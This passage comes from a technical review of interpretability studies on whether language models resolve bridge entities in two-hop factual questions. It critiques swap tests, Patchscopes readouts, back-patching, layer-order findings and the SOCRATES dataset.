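They then calculated whether each prompt's consistency score starts to rise as α increases from zero, and counted the prompt as passing if it does. The share of passing prompts peaks at 0.64 in layer 30 of the 7B model and does not improve with model size. A randomly initialised model gave 0.5, which confirms the chance level. The best prompt types include the founder of a person's undergraduate university, with shares of 0.86, 0.81 and 0.82.

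This connects the name to the final prediction in many prompts, but the link could be very weak, because the method records only the direction of the change caused by a tiny push, not its size. A push towards another singer's name would have been a better comparison than an untrained model. If a push towards "Michael" also brought the two predictions closer together, the test would be detecting that both prompts concern a musician's mother, not Stevie Wonder in particular.

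To look for both hops together, Yang and colleagues counted the prompts that pass both tests at the same layer. In the 7B model, the share peaks at 0.46 with the subject swap and 0.38 with the relation swap, against 0.25 if each test were a coin toss. With the relation swap, the peak rises to 0.43 in the 70B model. But comparing these shares with 0.25 only tests whether the two hops occur, not whether they are connected. If the tests succeeded independently, the joint share at any layer could be at most the product of their separate peaks. For the 7B model, that is 0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45 with the subject swap and 0.63 × 0.64 = 0.40 with the relation swap. The observed shares are close to these limits or lower, so they give no sign that the second hop succeeds more often where the first one does.

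The abstract reports that the pathway operates in more than 80% of prompts for some types, but the threshold for the joint test was 0.64, which is 0.8 squared. In the three models, 7, 3 and 12 types exceed this threshold with the subject swap, and 3, 3 and 9 exceed it with the relation swap.

### What the two swaps can exclude

The subject swap can't exclude association, because a model that ignored the word "singer" would pass too.

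The relation swap keeps the song but replaces "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of". If the title alone determined how readable "Stevie Wonder" is, about half the prompts would pass, but 76% do in the 70B model. So association that doesn't depend on the wording can't be the whole explanation. But the swap changes more than the relation. The word "singer" may raise the scores of all singers' names. A name could also follow "the singer of" a song more easily than "a plagiarist of" it, because "the singer" refers to a definite person.

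The replacement phrases in the paper's appendix vary in how well they deal with this. For songs, one of the four is "a singer covering" the song "without permission", which keeps the word "singer" but ends in "permission" instead of the title, so the readout comes from a different word. Three of the four phrases for anthems have the same problem. Other replacements only add a negation, as in "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital". These could make the model look worse than it is, since it may name Croatia despite the "not", much as one of the models in the earlier co-occurrence studies completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

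The replacements for "the spouse of" are much better, because the father, mother, child and sibling of the same person are all real people closely linked to the subject. For universities, "the alma mater of" the founder replaces the university that he founded. Analyzing these swaps separately would be more informative than the overall average.

### Crossing the song with the relation

The two swaps give three prompts: the original, one with a different song, and one with a different relation. A fourth prompt, with both changed, lets us check whether the song and the relation have a combined effect beyond their separate ones. The numbers below are invented logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, for "Stevie Wonder" at the end of each description.

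| | the singer of | a plagiarist of |
|---|---|---|
| "Superstition" | 9 | 7 |
| "Thriller" | 4 | 2 |

Changing the song lowers the score from 9 to 4, and changing the relation lowers it from 9 to 7, so this model passes both swaps. Yet "Superstition" adds 5 points whichever relation comes before it, and "singer" adds 2 points whichever song comes after it. The interaction measures what is left after these separate effects:

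interaction = 9 − 4 − 7 + 2 = 0

The model adds one bonus to Stevie Wonder's score for his link to the song and another for being a singer. If the first score were 11 instead of 9, the interaction would be 2, meaning that two extra points would appear only when "singer" and "Superstition" appear together.

Real models combine information in this additive way. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied single-fact prompts, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. It measured how much each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step, contributes directly to the score of each possible answer. Some heads read mainly from the subject and extract the same attributes whatever the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read mainly from the relation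 and promote many answers of the right kind, such as cities after "has the capital city". A third group does both. The correct answer scores highest because both the subject and the relation add to its score.

This also means that an interaction of zero doesn't show that the model has failed to find the singer. In the invented example, Stevie Wonder is the only person with both bonuses, so his name could easily rank first. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) shows that adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation can produce correct answers. It uses linear rules of the kind described earlier, which add a term that depends on the subject to a fixed offset for the relation. When the offset for capitals was combined with a subject term made for largest cities, the rule still named the capitals of 12 countries, as many as with the subject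 term made for capitals, while the offset alone named none.

Addition works poorly when two singers are closely linked to the same song, such as the original performer and someone who recorded a well-known cover. Both singers would receive both bonuses, so the model would need something more to distinguish "the singer who first recorded" the song from "the singer who covered" it.

### Subtracting a matched distractor

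The interaction needs one more correction. Yang and colleagues' score is a log probability, which depends on the scores of all the other words in the vocabulary:

log p(name) = z(name) − log Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here z is a logit, and the sum, called the normaliser, runs over the whole vocabulary. Each of the four prompts has its own normaliser. Suppose its logarithm is 11 for "the singer of 'Thriller'" and 12 for the other three prompts. The additive logits in the table then give log probabilities of −3, −7, −5 and −10. Their interaction is −3 + 7 + 5 − 10 = −1, although the logits for "Stevie Wonder" are unchanged.

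Subtracting the score of another name at the same hidden state removes this problem, because both names have the same normaliser:

log p(bridge) − log p(distractor) = z(bridge) − z(distractor)

The subtraction also removes anything that raises both names equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name next. The more closely the distractor matches the bridge entity, the more of these unwanted effects cancel.

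A distractor can't replace the fourth prompt, though. In the earlier Nolan and DiCaprio example, suppose (again with invented numbers) that a readout favours Nolan by 3 points after "the director of Inception" and DiCaprio by 1 point after "the star of Inception". This 4-point shift would suggest that the model distinguished the two relations, but it could also arise because "director" favours directors in general and "star" favours actors. If the readout also favours Nolan by 2 points after "the director of Jaws" and DiCaprio by 2 points after "the star of Jaws", the preference shifts by 4 points for both films and the interaction is zero.

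The comparison between Mozart's parents in the previous section has the same gap. "Maria" may rise relative to "Leopold" after "mother" partly because "mother" favours women's names. Repeating the comparison with another composer's name in place of Mozart's would show how much of the effect is specific to Mozart.

### What a positive interaction leaves open

A positive interaction would show that the readout responds to this song and this relation together, but not how the model came to do so. The phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" may have appeared before "Stevie Wonder" in training, and the model may have learned to continue the phrase as a whole. Testing less familiar wordings, such as "the vocalist on", would help, although no paraphrase can fully separate such a learned continuation from knowledge of the fact.

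Part of an interaction can also come from how the model mixes its inputs and not reflect anything meaningful. For instance, LayerNorm rescales each hidden state by a different factor, which can stretch the gap between two names more in one prompt than in another. Subtracting a distractor doesn't correct for this.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) examines this problem in arithmetic, where the intermediate result may be a sum of two numbers that the model never writes. It first checks whether a probe, a classifier trained on hidden states, reads the sum better than it could if the state held only separate traces of the two numbers. This is similar to testing for an interaction above zero. It then compares problems that differ only in a plus or minus sign, a form of relation swap. This second step is necessary because a state that mixes two numbers in almost any nonlinear way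 makes many combinations of them readable. In one model, probes could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy.

To decide how large an effect should count, Shalev Merin generated 420 sets of artificial hidden states that mixed the inputs without giving the sum a special role, then set the threshold at about one and a half times the largest effect in any set. A test of bridge entities could likewise use artificial states that mix song and relation without favouring the correct singer. Passing that test still wouldn't show that the model uses the bridge entity to reach its answer. In small transformers trained from scratch, Shalev Merin's test was also positive at places where the value was readable but had no effect on the answer.

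### Later experiments with similar controls

Several later experiments use parts of this design, but none of those described here crosses the song with the relation in a two-hop question and reads out the bridge entity. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a similar design with one-hop questions. In one example, they replace the software name SLIB with JDeveloper in two questions, one about the developer and one about the programming language. Each time, they measure how the score of "Oracle Corporation" changes relative to the score of "Java". For JDeveloper, "Oracle Corporation" is the correct answer to the first question and "Java" to the second, so each serves as a distractor for the other.

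If Δ is the change in Oracle's lead over Java when JDeveloper replaces SLIB, their two measures are

selective part = ½ (Δ in the developer question − Δ in the language question)

shared part = ½ (Δ in the developer question + Δ in the language question)

The selective part is half of the interaction described above, with the distractor already subtracted. Chen and colleagues use it to measure how much of an entity's effect carries over from one question to another. They record how the replacement changes the hidden states halfway through the model in questions about one relation, then add that change to the hidden states in a question about the other relation.

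In Llama 3.2 1B, this removed 49% of the error left by a prediction of no change, but the error on the selective part grew by about 11%. The shift that carried over was mainly one common to both questions. This is consistent with the name bringing up its associates in general and the question determining which of them matters. Larger Qwen and Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better on the selective part with one set of new entities. Chen and colleagues score complete answers at the output, so these results don't show how readable a bridge entity would be in a middle layer.

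*Relation Before Entity* (2026) also varies the entity and the relation separately in one-hop questions. It copies hidden states from one prompt into a second prompt with a different entity and relation. If the model then applies the copied relation to the second prompt's entity, the relation has transferred without the first prompt's answer. In every model tested, this happened most often at the same middle layer where the copied relation had the strongest influence in the study's other experiment. The relation therefore seems to be present at that layer in a form separable from the entity, as an additive account would require.

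*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a study of two-hop questions, includes a control with the wrong bridge entity. It tests Google's Gemma 3 4B on prompts like "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Besides the logit lens, it uses the Jacobian lens, which first estimates how a change in a middle layer usually affects the output. Across the 25 American questions that the model answers correctly, the Jacobian lens typically places the right state among its top five words at the city's name from layer 7 onwards, while the logit lens does so only from layer 22. A state taken from another question, such as California for Dallas, never enters the top five at the city's name with either lens.

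This excludes a general preference for the names of states. But the wrong state is much less closely associated with Dallas than Texas is, so the control amounts to another subject swap. The relation also stays the same. "Texas" might be just as readable in a question about the mayor of Dallas, and its appearance at layer 7 would then be weak evidence of the first hop.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, provide evidence from the opposite kind of case, one where the bridge entity is hard to find. They give Llama 3 3B ten solved examples and then a new item. In one task, the item is a film title and the model must give the director's birth year. The logit lens never shows the director's name before the answer, even though the analysis includes only films for which the model can complete each step separately and also gives the correct year. A second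 readout based on Patchscopes gave similar results. In other tasks, such as finding the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, the intermediate word is clearly readable.

Films and their directors often appear together in text, so if a title alone brought its closest associates to the top of a readout, the director should have appeared here. But Khandelwal and Pavlick measure one divided by the name's rank. A director ranked thousandth, about the average rank of a correct answer in the earlier study of subject names, would score only 0.001. The title may therefore still make the director's name somewhat more likely, and a swap test based on log probabilities could detect an effect of that size.

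## Patchscopes on right answers, wrong answers and longer chains

The swap tests covered every prompt, whether or not the model could answer it. Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model answers correctly with questions that it gets wrong although it knows both facts. In four of the six models they tested, the difference in how often the bridge entity was readable was small or absent. If a readable bridge entity were a sign of successful two-step reasoning, it should turn up much more often before right answers.

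### The questions and their filters

Biran and colleagues generated 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. They first chose the bridge entities with the most recorded facts within each of several types, then attached a fact on either side. The bridge entities are therefore well documented and probably famous, which makes them more likely to appear in generated text by chance.

For each model, they dropped the questions that it still answered correctly when the subject or the first relation was left out. Leaving out the subject was meant to catch guesses that name a popular entity, and leaving out the first relation was meant to catch strong links between subject and answer. Together, the two filters removed between 10% and 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

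Both filters check only the answer. Biran and colleagues could also have tested the readout by running Patchscopes on the shortened prompts. If it yielded John Lennon at "Imagine" almost as often in "The spouse of Imagine is" as in the full question, the title alone would explain most of the readouts.

From the remaining questions, they drew two groups for each model. In the first group, the model correctly answers both the two-hop question and the question about the first fact. In the second, it correctly answers the separate question about each fact but fails the two-hop question. They sampled up to 100 questions per type of bridge entity for the first group and up to 50 for the second, which gave 172 to 656 right answers and 202 to 595 wrong answers per model.

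### What counts as a hit

The main readout comes from the last token of the subject. Under the generous scoring rule described earlier, a source layer counts as a success if at least one of its texts is about the bridge entity, and a question counts as a success if at least one source layer does. With three texts for each pair of source and target layers, a 32-layer model has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 chances to succeed on each question, and LLaMA 3 70B, with 80 layers, has 19,200.

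With so many attempts, even very rare accidents matter. Suppose that one text in 5,000 named the bridge entity by chance and that these accidents were independent. The share of questions with at least one hit would then be

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^3,072 ≈ 46%

This happens to equal the rate that Biran and colleagues report for LLaMA 3 8B. But real accidents are not independent, because texts generated from the same state resemble one another. The same accident rate would therefore produce fewer successes than it would if accidents were independent. Accidents spread evenly over the source layers would also put the first hit near layer 14 on average, whereas in this model it came at about layer 9 for right answers. Evenly spread noise therefore does not fully explain the results, though noise concentrated in the early layers could produce the same pattern.

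A distractor baseline would show how many hits to expect. For "the performer of Imagine", a search of the same texts for a musician unconnected to the song would measure how often a name turns up by chance. A search for Phil Spector, who co-produced the song, would measure how often other people associated with it turn up. Biran and colleagues report neither baseline.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much chance hits can raise a Patchscopes score. They wrote biographies of 72 made-up people, shuffled the attributes so that nobody could guess them from a name, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the texts. They then used a copy of the model without this training to describe the trained model's hidden states, and counted a hit if any target layer produced the right attribute. Patchscopes scored 24% for a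 person's favourite sport and 27% for their favourite board game, but 0% for food and 1% for drink.

For comparison, they put the same questions to a chat version of the model, without any hidden states, as many times as the model has layers. It scored 19% for both sport and board game and 0% for food and drink. There are few well-known sports and board games, so one of many guesses will often be right. The same is probably true of bridge entities, so a readout of a country needs a higher baseline than a readout of a person.

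In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained only the model that writes the descriptions on facts about invented people. The model that supplied the hidden states had no training data about these people, so a faithful readout should have failed. Patchscopes nevertheless gave the right attribute in 24% to 50% of cases. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were lucky guesses. But a method that makes only one attempt still reached 45% for favourite food, which is hard to explain by luck. The describing model can evidently recognise a name in the hidden state and add facts from its own training, a possibility that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had acknowledged. In Biran and colleagues' experiment, the same model supplies the hidden states and describes them, so some of the bridge readouts could also arise this way.

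Biran and colleagues' map of successful patches is consistent with this concern. Patches from later source layers succeed almost only when the state is inserted after the last layer, which is roughly the logit lens. Patches from early source layers depend on further computation in the target prompt. Biran and colleagues count this as an advantage of Patchscopes because it finds entities that a logit lens would miss, but the target prompt also has the most opportunity to add the entity's name in these readouts.

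### Right answers and wrong answers

The table shows the share of questions for which Patchscopes produced the entity from at least one source layer, and the mean layer at which it first did so. Each cell lists the figure for right answers, then the figure for wrong answers.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at subject token | Mean first layer | Correct answer at final token | Mean first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
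| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 73% / 47% | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 71% / 33% | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 74% / 40% | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 86% / 50% | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 80% / 65% | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 77% / 52% | 13.5 / 17.2 |

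The bridge entity was readable at the subject token in 41% to 78% of cases. In LLaMA 3 8B, the rate was 46% for both right and wrong answers, and in Pythia 6.9B it was slightly higher for wrong answers.

The similar rates don't favour either the resolution or the association account, because the model has learned the first fact in both groups. If the model resolves "the performer of Imagine", it may complete this step every time and fail only later, when retrieving the spouse. If the title alone is enough to retrieve John Lennon, it will do so regardless of the rest of the question. The rates do show, however, that a readable bridge entity is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer correctly.

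The gaps of 15 points in LLaMA 2 7B and 12 points in Pythia 12B are too large to be sampling error. The bridge entity may contribute to the right answers, but other differences between the two groups could also explain the gaps. The groups contain different mixtures of entity types, and the questions that a model answers correctly may concern more familiar subjects, whose associated entities are easier to read out. Biran and colleagues did not match the groups on entity type or familiarity.

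The readout rates also do not rise with two-hop ability across models. The two Pythia models have the highest rates, at 61% to 78%, but they answered so few questions correctly that their samples of right answers are less than half the size of any LLaMA model's.

The readouts at the final token give some idea of how often Patchscopes errs. It missed the answer for 14% to 29% of the questions that the model answered correctly. Biran and colleagues attribute these misses to the approximations in decoding a hidden state. Patchscopes also produced the correct answer for 33% to 65% of the questions that the model answered wrongly. The model may have represented the correct answer but given another word a higher score. Or these may be accidental hits, in which case the bridge readouts are likely to include some accidental hits too.

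### The order of the layers

Biran and colleagues argue for sequential reasoning mainly from the layers where the entities first appear. On average, in all six models and both groups, the bridge entity becomes readable at the subject token in an earlier layer than the answer does at the final token. They conclude that the early layers identify who performed "Imagine", the middle layers pass the result to the end of the prompt, and the later layers retrieve his spouse.

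To test the middle step, they blocked the final token's attention to the subject token in windows of seven layers and checked whether the output changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the final token, using Patchscopes and the updates from the attention and MLP steps. At least one of these tests was positive in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers. But blocking attention also cuts off everything else the subject token contributes, including the identity of the song, which a model would need even if it went directly from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono".

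They also report that the bridge entity generally becomes readable later when the model answers wrongly. This holds for the averages in four of the six models. The difference is three layers in LLaMA 3 8B and about two in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, but only a fraction of a layer in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity becomes readable earlier on average when the answer is wrong.

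*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) supports the overall layer order without using a readout. It changes one fact by editing the weights of a single layer, then tests the model on two-hop questions that depend on the new fact. The edit works best in early layers when the fact is the first hop and in late layers when it is the second. Repeating the edit in several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points over a single edit.

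This is good evidence that models tend to use the first fact earlier than the second, and that many answers depend on both. It doesn't show how a model retrieves the first fact. An edit that credits "Imagine" to a new performer might change whom the model recalls from the title, whether or not the prompt contains the word "performer".

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspect that models fail when they identify the bridge entity too late, in layers that no longer store the second fact. To test this, they recorded a hidden state in one layer, reran the prompt, and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer, so that the layers in between could process it again. This method, which they call back-patching, doesn't require knowing the bridge entity or the answer.

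For 32% to 66% of the questions answered wrongly, depending on the model and the token, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The highest figure comes from the subject token in Pythia 6.9B. Early source layers worked best at the subject token, at least in LLaMA 2 13B, the model charted in the main text. At the final token, late source layers and early target layers worked best.

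A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers and LLaMA 3 70B has 3,160, and a question counts as a success if any one pair works. Biran and colleagues say the figures show the method's potential, and that it isn't practical without a way to choose the layers in advance. They also report that accuracy stays at 100% on questions the model already answered correctly, but this requires only one pair per question that leaves the answer intact.

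With so many attempts, some repairs could come from almost any disturbance to the model. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) controls for this in a patching study of school maths problems. It takes about 65,000 successful patches in LLaMA 3.1 8B and replaces the hidden state in each with a random vector of the same length. Of these patches, 20.7% still succeed, so the content of the hidden state matters in most cases, but not all.

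The remaining fifth would matter more under the rule that any pair counts. If a question had ten successful pairs and each had an independent 20.7% chance of working with a random vector, at least one would still work about 90% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, since such successes are likely to cluster in the same questions. Maths problems may also behave differently from factual ones. But without a random-vector control, we can't tell how much of the 66% depends on what the later layers had computed.

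Even if a repair depends on the hidden state's content, it could work for several reasons. Yu and colleagues trace many two-hop failures to a different problem, conflicting scores at the stage where the model selects the attribute that fits the relation. But their remedy, back attention, resembles back-patching. It adds an attention step that lets lower layers use hidden states from higher layers at other positions, and it improved the accuracy of four language models on five reasoning datasets. Access to higher-layer states can apparently help whether the model found the bridge entity too late or chose the wrong name from several.

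The explanation by Biran and colleagues is still in use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), for example, cites bridge entities that resolve too late as a cause of failure and back-patching as a way to restore the missing step. This may well be right for many questions, but it doesn't rule out association, because a second pass through the early layers would help a model recall John Lennon's wife even if the title alone had led it to Lennon.

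### Longer chains

If models work through facts in layer order, the order should also hold in longer questions. Liu and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that require two to four facts. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the country of citizenship of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The bridge entities are, in order, John Lennon, Yoko Ono and Japan, and the answer is Tokyo.

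The experiments used GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and focused on questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could also recall each individual fact. There were 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions of this kind for Llama 3, and 233, 133 and 42 for GPT-J.

Their Patchscopes procedure follows Biran and colleagues' procedure, except for the similarity filters mentioned earlier. These filters are meant to catch accidental mentions of common entities such as countries and cities. One removes the 90% of texts least similar to their question across the whole dataset, and another does the same within each question.

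These filters reduce accidental matches but do not control for association with the subject. They should remove a stray mention of Japan in an unrelated text, but they are much less likely to remove a text about Phil Spector from the results for "Imagine", because a text about the song's producer resembles a question about the song.

In four-hop questions, the final answer could become readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Without filters, Llama 3's answer first became readable at the final token at layer 4.24 on average, and the first bridge entity at the subject token at layer 5.61. In the example, "Tokyo" would be readable before "John Lennon". Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and argue that it contradicts any mechanism that must find each bridge entity before moving on to the next.

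The size of the effect depends on the filter and the model. In Llama 3, the gap shrinks from 1.37 layers without filters to 0.78 with filtering within each question and 0.17 with filtering across the dataset. In GPT-J, the four-hop answer appears at layer 9.47 on average, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.37.

The averages for two-hop questions show no inversion in either model, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. The order varies more across individual questions. For Llama 3, Liu and colleagues also compared the two layers within each question where both entities were readable, and the table shows which came first.

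| Hops | Questions | Final answer first | Same layer | First bridge entity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 12.9% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

If the first successful layers for both entities were random draws from the same range, each order would be equally common. The three-hop results are close to that even split. In the two-hop questions, the bridge entity has only a moderate lead, and the order is reversed in more than a third of them. An average order therefore doesn't establish that a model follows that order in each question.

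The first-hit layer is also sensitive to noise, because one accidental match in an early layer can replace a genuine match in a much later one. This could explain part of the four-hop result. The word "capital" alone may make a model generate the names of capitals, and one of the many generated texts may then mention Tokyo. If longer chains end more often in well-known places, the final answer would appear earlier as the chain grows, even if the model had not worked it out. Counting how often Paris or Berlin appears in the same texts would test this, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a count.

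Csordás and colleagues avoid this problem because they measure the influence of layers instead of reading out names. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skip one layer at a time and measure how much this affects the computation for later tokens. They summarise the result as a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence:

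d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

Here l is the layer number and e_l is its influence. If models used later layers for later hops, d should rise with the number of hops. It did not for MQuAKE questions, but there were only 20 questions for each number of hops. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that the score is also an average over all the tokens in the answer. Many of those may need no reasoning, which could hide extra depth in the ones that do.

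Some models resolve the hops in order across their layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on chains of facts and found, using probes and interventions, that the models looked up one bridge entity after another in successive layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar order. By layer 5, the bridge entity has a high probability at the first relation, and only after that layer does the answer become more likely at the second relation. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence from models trained on chains may not apply to models trained on ordinary text.

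### Broad recall followed by selection

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues extend Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall, in which early layers enrich the subject's representation and later attention extracts the requested attribute. They propose that when a model processes a multi-hop question, its early layers recall many related entities at once, including some from later hops, and attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer.

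The paper calls recall vertical when it builds up over the layers at one token, and horizontal when it builds up as the model reads more of the question. In the example, the words about citizenship and a capital might make "Tokyo" likely at the end of the question before the model has connected it to John Lennon. The paper compares this early signal to intuition because the signal can influence the answer without taking part in the earlier steps.

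They describe the probability of the answer as a sum over several paths:

P(answer) ≈ P(step-by-step path) × P(each hop succeeds) + P(direct path) × P(answer given direct path) + contributions from other paths

In a two-hop question, the direct path corresponds to the shortcut account. When the first term dominates, the readouts will tend to show the bridge entity before the answer, as Biran and colleagues found, but the answer can appear first when the direct path is strong. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens recall in the early layers, and chain of thought helps because the names the model writes make the next fact easier to recall.

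Liu and colleagues don't estimate how much each path contributes, so the formula can fit almost any order of readouts. The mixture it describes may well be realistic, but the formula makes few predictions that could prove it wrong.

Their causal test asks whether the early signal at the final token affects the answer. They run the question once normally and once with random noise added to the subject's embedding. They then repeat the normal run but replace the activation at one token and layer with its counterpart from the noisy run. The effect is

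effect = P(correct answer, normal run) − P(correct answer, one activation replaced)

In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens had more effect than replacing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing them at the last tokens had much less effect than at the subject. Attention in the deeper layers at the final token also had a clear effect that grew with the number of hops, which is consistent with late selection.

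This test shows where information that depends on the subject affects the answer. It doesn't identify the information, which could be the identity of "Imagine", a bridge entity or the answer itself. The results also don't match the inversion well. Llama 3 shows the inversion most clearly in four-hop questions, where the early signal at the final token has little effect. The effect is stronger in GPT-J, but on average its first bridge entity becomes readable before the answer.

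### Does inversion favour association?

Broad recall resembles association because in both, the model recalls entities related to the subject before selecting one. Other readouts by Liu and colleagues also suggest broad recall. At the subject token in Llama 3's two-hop questions, the answer first appears at layer 5.20 on average, almost as early as the bridge entity at 4.61. In four-hop questions, the final answer appears there at layer 4.64, before the first bridge entity. A model that recalled many associates of the subject at once could produce this pattern, but one that strictly completed each hop before starting the next should not. With either filter, however, the final answer in four-hop questions appears at the subject token in a later layer than the first bridge entity does.

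The inversion concerns the order in which names become readable, while the association account is about whether the first relation affects their readability. Liu and colleagues did not vary the relation while keeping the subject fixed, so their results don't show whether John Lennon would be as readable after "the producer of Imagine" as after "the performer of Imagine". Even broad recall could depend on the relation, since they assume in their idea of horizontal recall that the words of the question influence which entities come up.

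They also examined questions for which the model lacked at least one of the single facts. In these cases, the first-hop entities were much less readable at the subject token. This makes it unlikely that the readouts for correctly answered questions are all accidents, but it doesn't distinguish resolution from association. A model that never learned who performed a song couldn't resolve the description, and the song's title would also be less likely to bring up the performer's name.

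## Questions whose subject and answer never share a document

The direct path from subject to answer in Liu and colleagues' formula complicates every experiment on two-hop questions. In their paper on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues tried to rule out this path with SOCRATES, a dataset of questions whose subject and answer never appear in the same document in a very large collection of training text. Some models of 2024 still answered many of these questions without chain of thought, which is hard to explain by a subject-answer shortcut. But SOCRATES doesn't exclude documents that mention the subject with the bridge entity, which are the ones that matter for the association account.

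### How Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES

Yang and colleagues first selected relations and facts that nobody is likely to have combined in writing. A year makes a useful bridge entity because it can join a person to an unrelated event. For example, someone writing about an actor has little reason to mention who hosted the Olympics in the year the actor was born.

Choosing questions carefully isn't enough, because a subject and answer may share documents for unrelated reasons, as Scarlett Johansson and the United States do. Yang and colleagues therefore searched about 4.8 billion documents and excluded every candidate question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them. This filter would exclude the Johansson question, which they use to introduce the problem.

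The search is strict because it counts two names as a match even when they appear in unrelated parts of a long document. But it can miss documents that use another name for the same person or place, and it can't cover the private training data of a model such as GPT-4o.

Balesni and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a model's success on real-world questions may depend on both facts having appeared together in pretraining. The search should also catch documents that state both facts of a question, because they have to mention its subject and answer.

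Yang and colleagues next removed questions open to the relation-answer shortcut, where a model might guess the answer from the wording alone. Biran and colleagues used shortened prompts for a similar purpose. Yang and colleagues also removed questions where a partial match between names could give the answer away. SOCRATES contains the 7,232 questions that remained.

To score a model, they use what they call latent composability, the share of two-hop questions that it answers correctly without chain of thought among those for which it knows both single facts:

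latent composability = N(both single facts and the two-hop answer correct) / N(both single facts correct)

Suppose a model knows both facts for 200 of 1,000 questions and gives the right two-hop answer to 50 of those. Its latent composability is 25%, although those 50 are only 5% of all the questions. This measure separates the ability to combine facts from the number of facts a model knows, which the swap tests in the "Superstition" paper did not do. But it doesn't distinguish facts the model barely recalls from those it recalls with near certainty.

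### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and found that the results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o reached a latent composability of 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. Both figures cover only questions whose single facts the model knows, so the gap can't be due to missing knowledge of those facts. Models also did much better when they could write out the intermediate step.

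The result for countries is strong evidence against the shortcut account as a general explanation of correct two-hop answers. That account could still hold only if GPT-4o's private training data contain most of the subject-answer pairs missing from 4.8 billion public documents. The result for years shows that a model can know two facts, even very well-known ones, and still fail to combine them.

Scores were about three times as high on questions that allowed shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also found that the subject and answer appeared together in the documents for 85.3% of the questions in an earlier dataset, so a score on that dataset could greatly overstate how much latent reasoning a model does.

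Shortcuts may not account for the whole threefold difference. Famous subjects share documents with so many other entities that the filter tends to remove them and keep less famous ones. A model may recall facts about a less famous subject well enough to answer a direct question, but too weakly or too late to use them in a second step. Measuring the effect of shortcuts alone would require comparing questions whose subjects are equally famous.

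### The OLMo checkpoints

Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo 7B through training using checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points. In 13 of 110 cases, the model came to answer the two-hop question correctly, and in 12 of those 13 it had learned both single facts first.

The model acquired the two-hop answer after both single facts in 12 of the 13 cases. If the order were random, the two-hop answer would have come last in about a third of cases, or four of the 13. We would expect it to come last this often if the model builds it out of the single facts. A directly learned link between subject and answer could have formed at any time, including before the model knew who or what connected them.

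Thirteen successes is a small number. Questions about single facts are also easier, so almost any process that learns harder questions later would produce a similar order. The checkpoints also can't separate resolution from association, since both depend on the same documents.

### Why country bridges are easier to read out

To check whether the models represent the bridge entity, Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B. The readout produced the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models also answer country questions best, so Yang and colleagues conclude that a model represents the bridge entity more often on the types of question with high latent composability.

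The resolution account explains this easily. A model has to work out the bridge entity before it can look up the second fact about it. When it works out the country, both the readout and the answer succeed, and when it doesn't work out the year, both fail.

The association account can explain it just as well, because SOCRATES restricts only one of the three pairs of names in a question:

| Pair | In the Johansson question | May the pair share documents in SOCRATES? | What shared documents could explain |
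|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer | Scarlett Johansson, United States | No | A correct answer that makes no use of 1984 |
| Subject and bridge entity | Scarlett Johansson, 1984 | Yes | A readout of 1984 whatever the question asks |
| Bridge entity and answer | 1984, United States | Yes | Recall of the second fact once 1984 is active |

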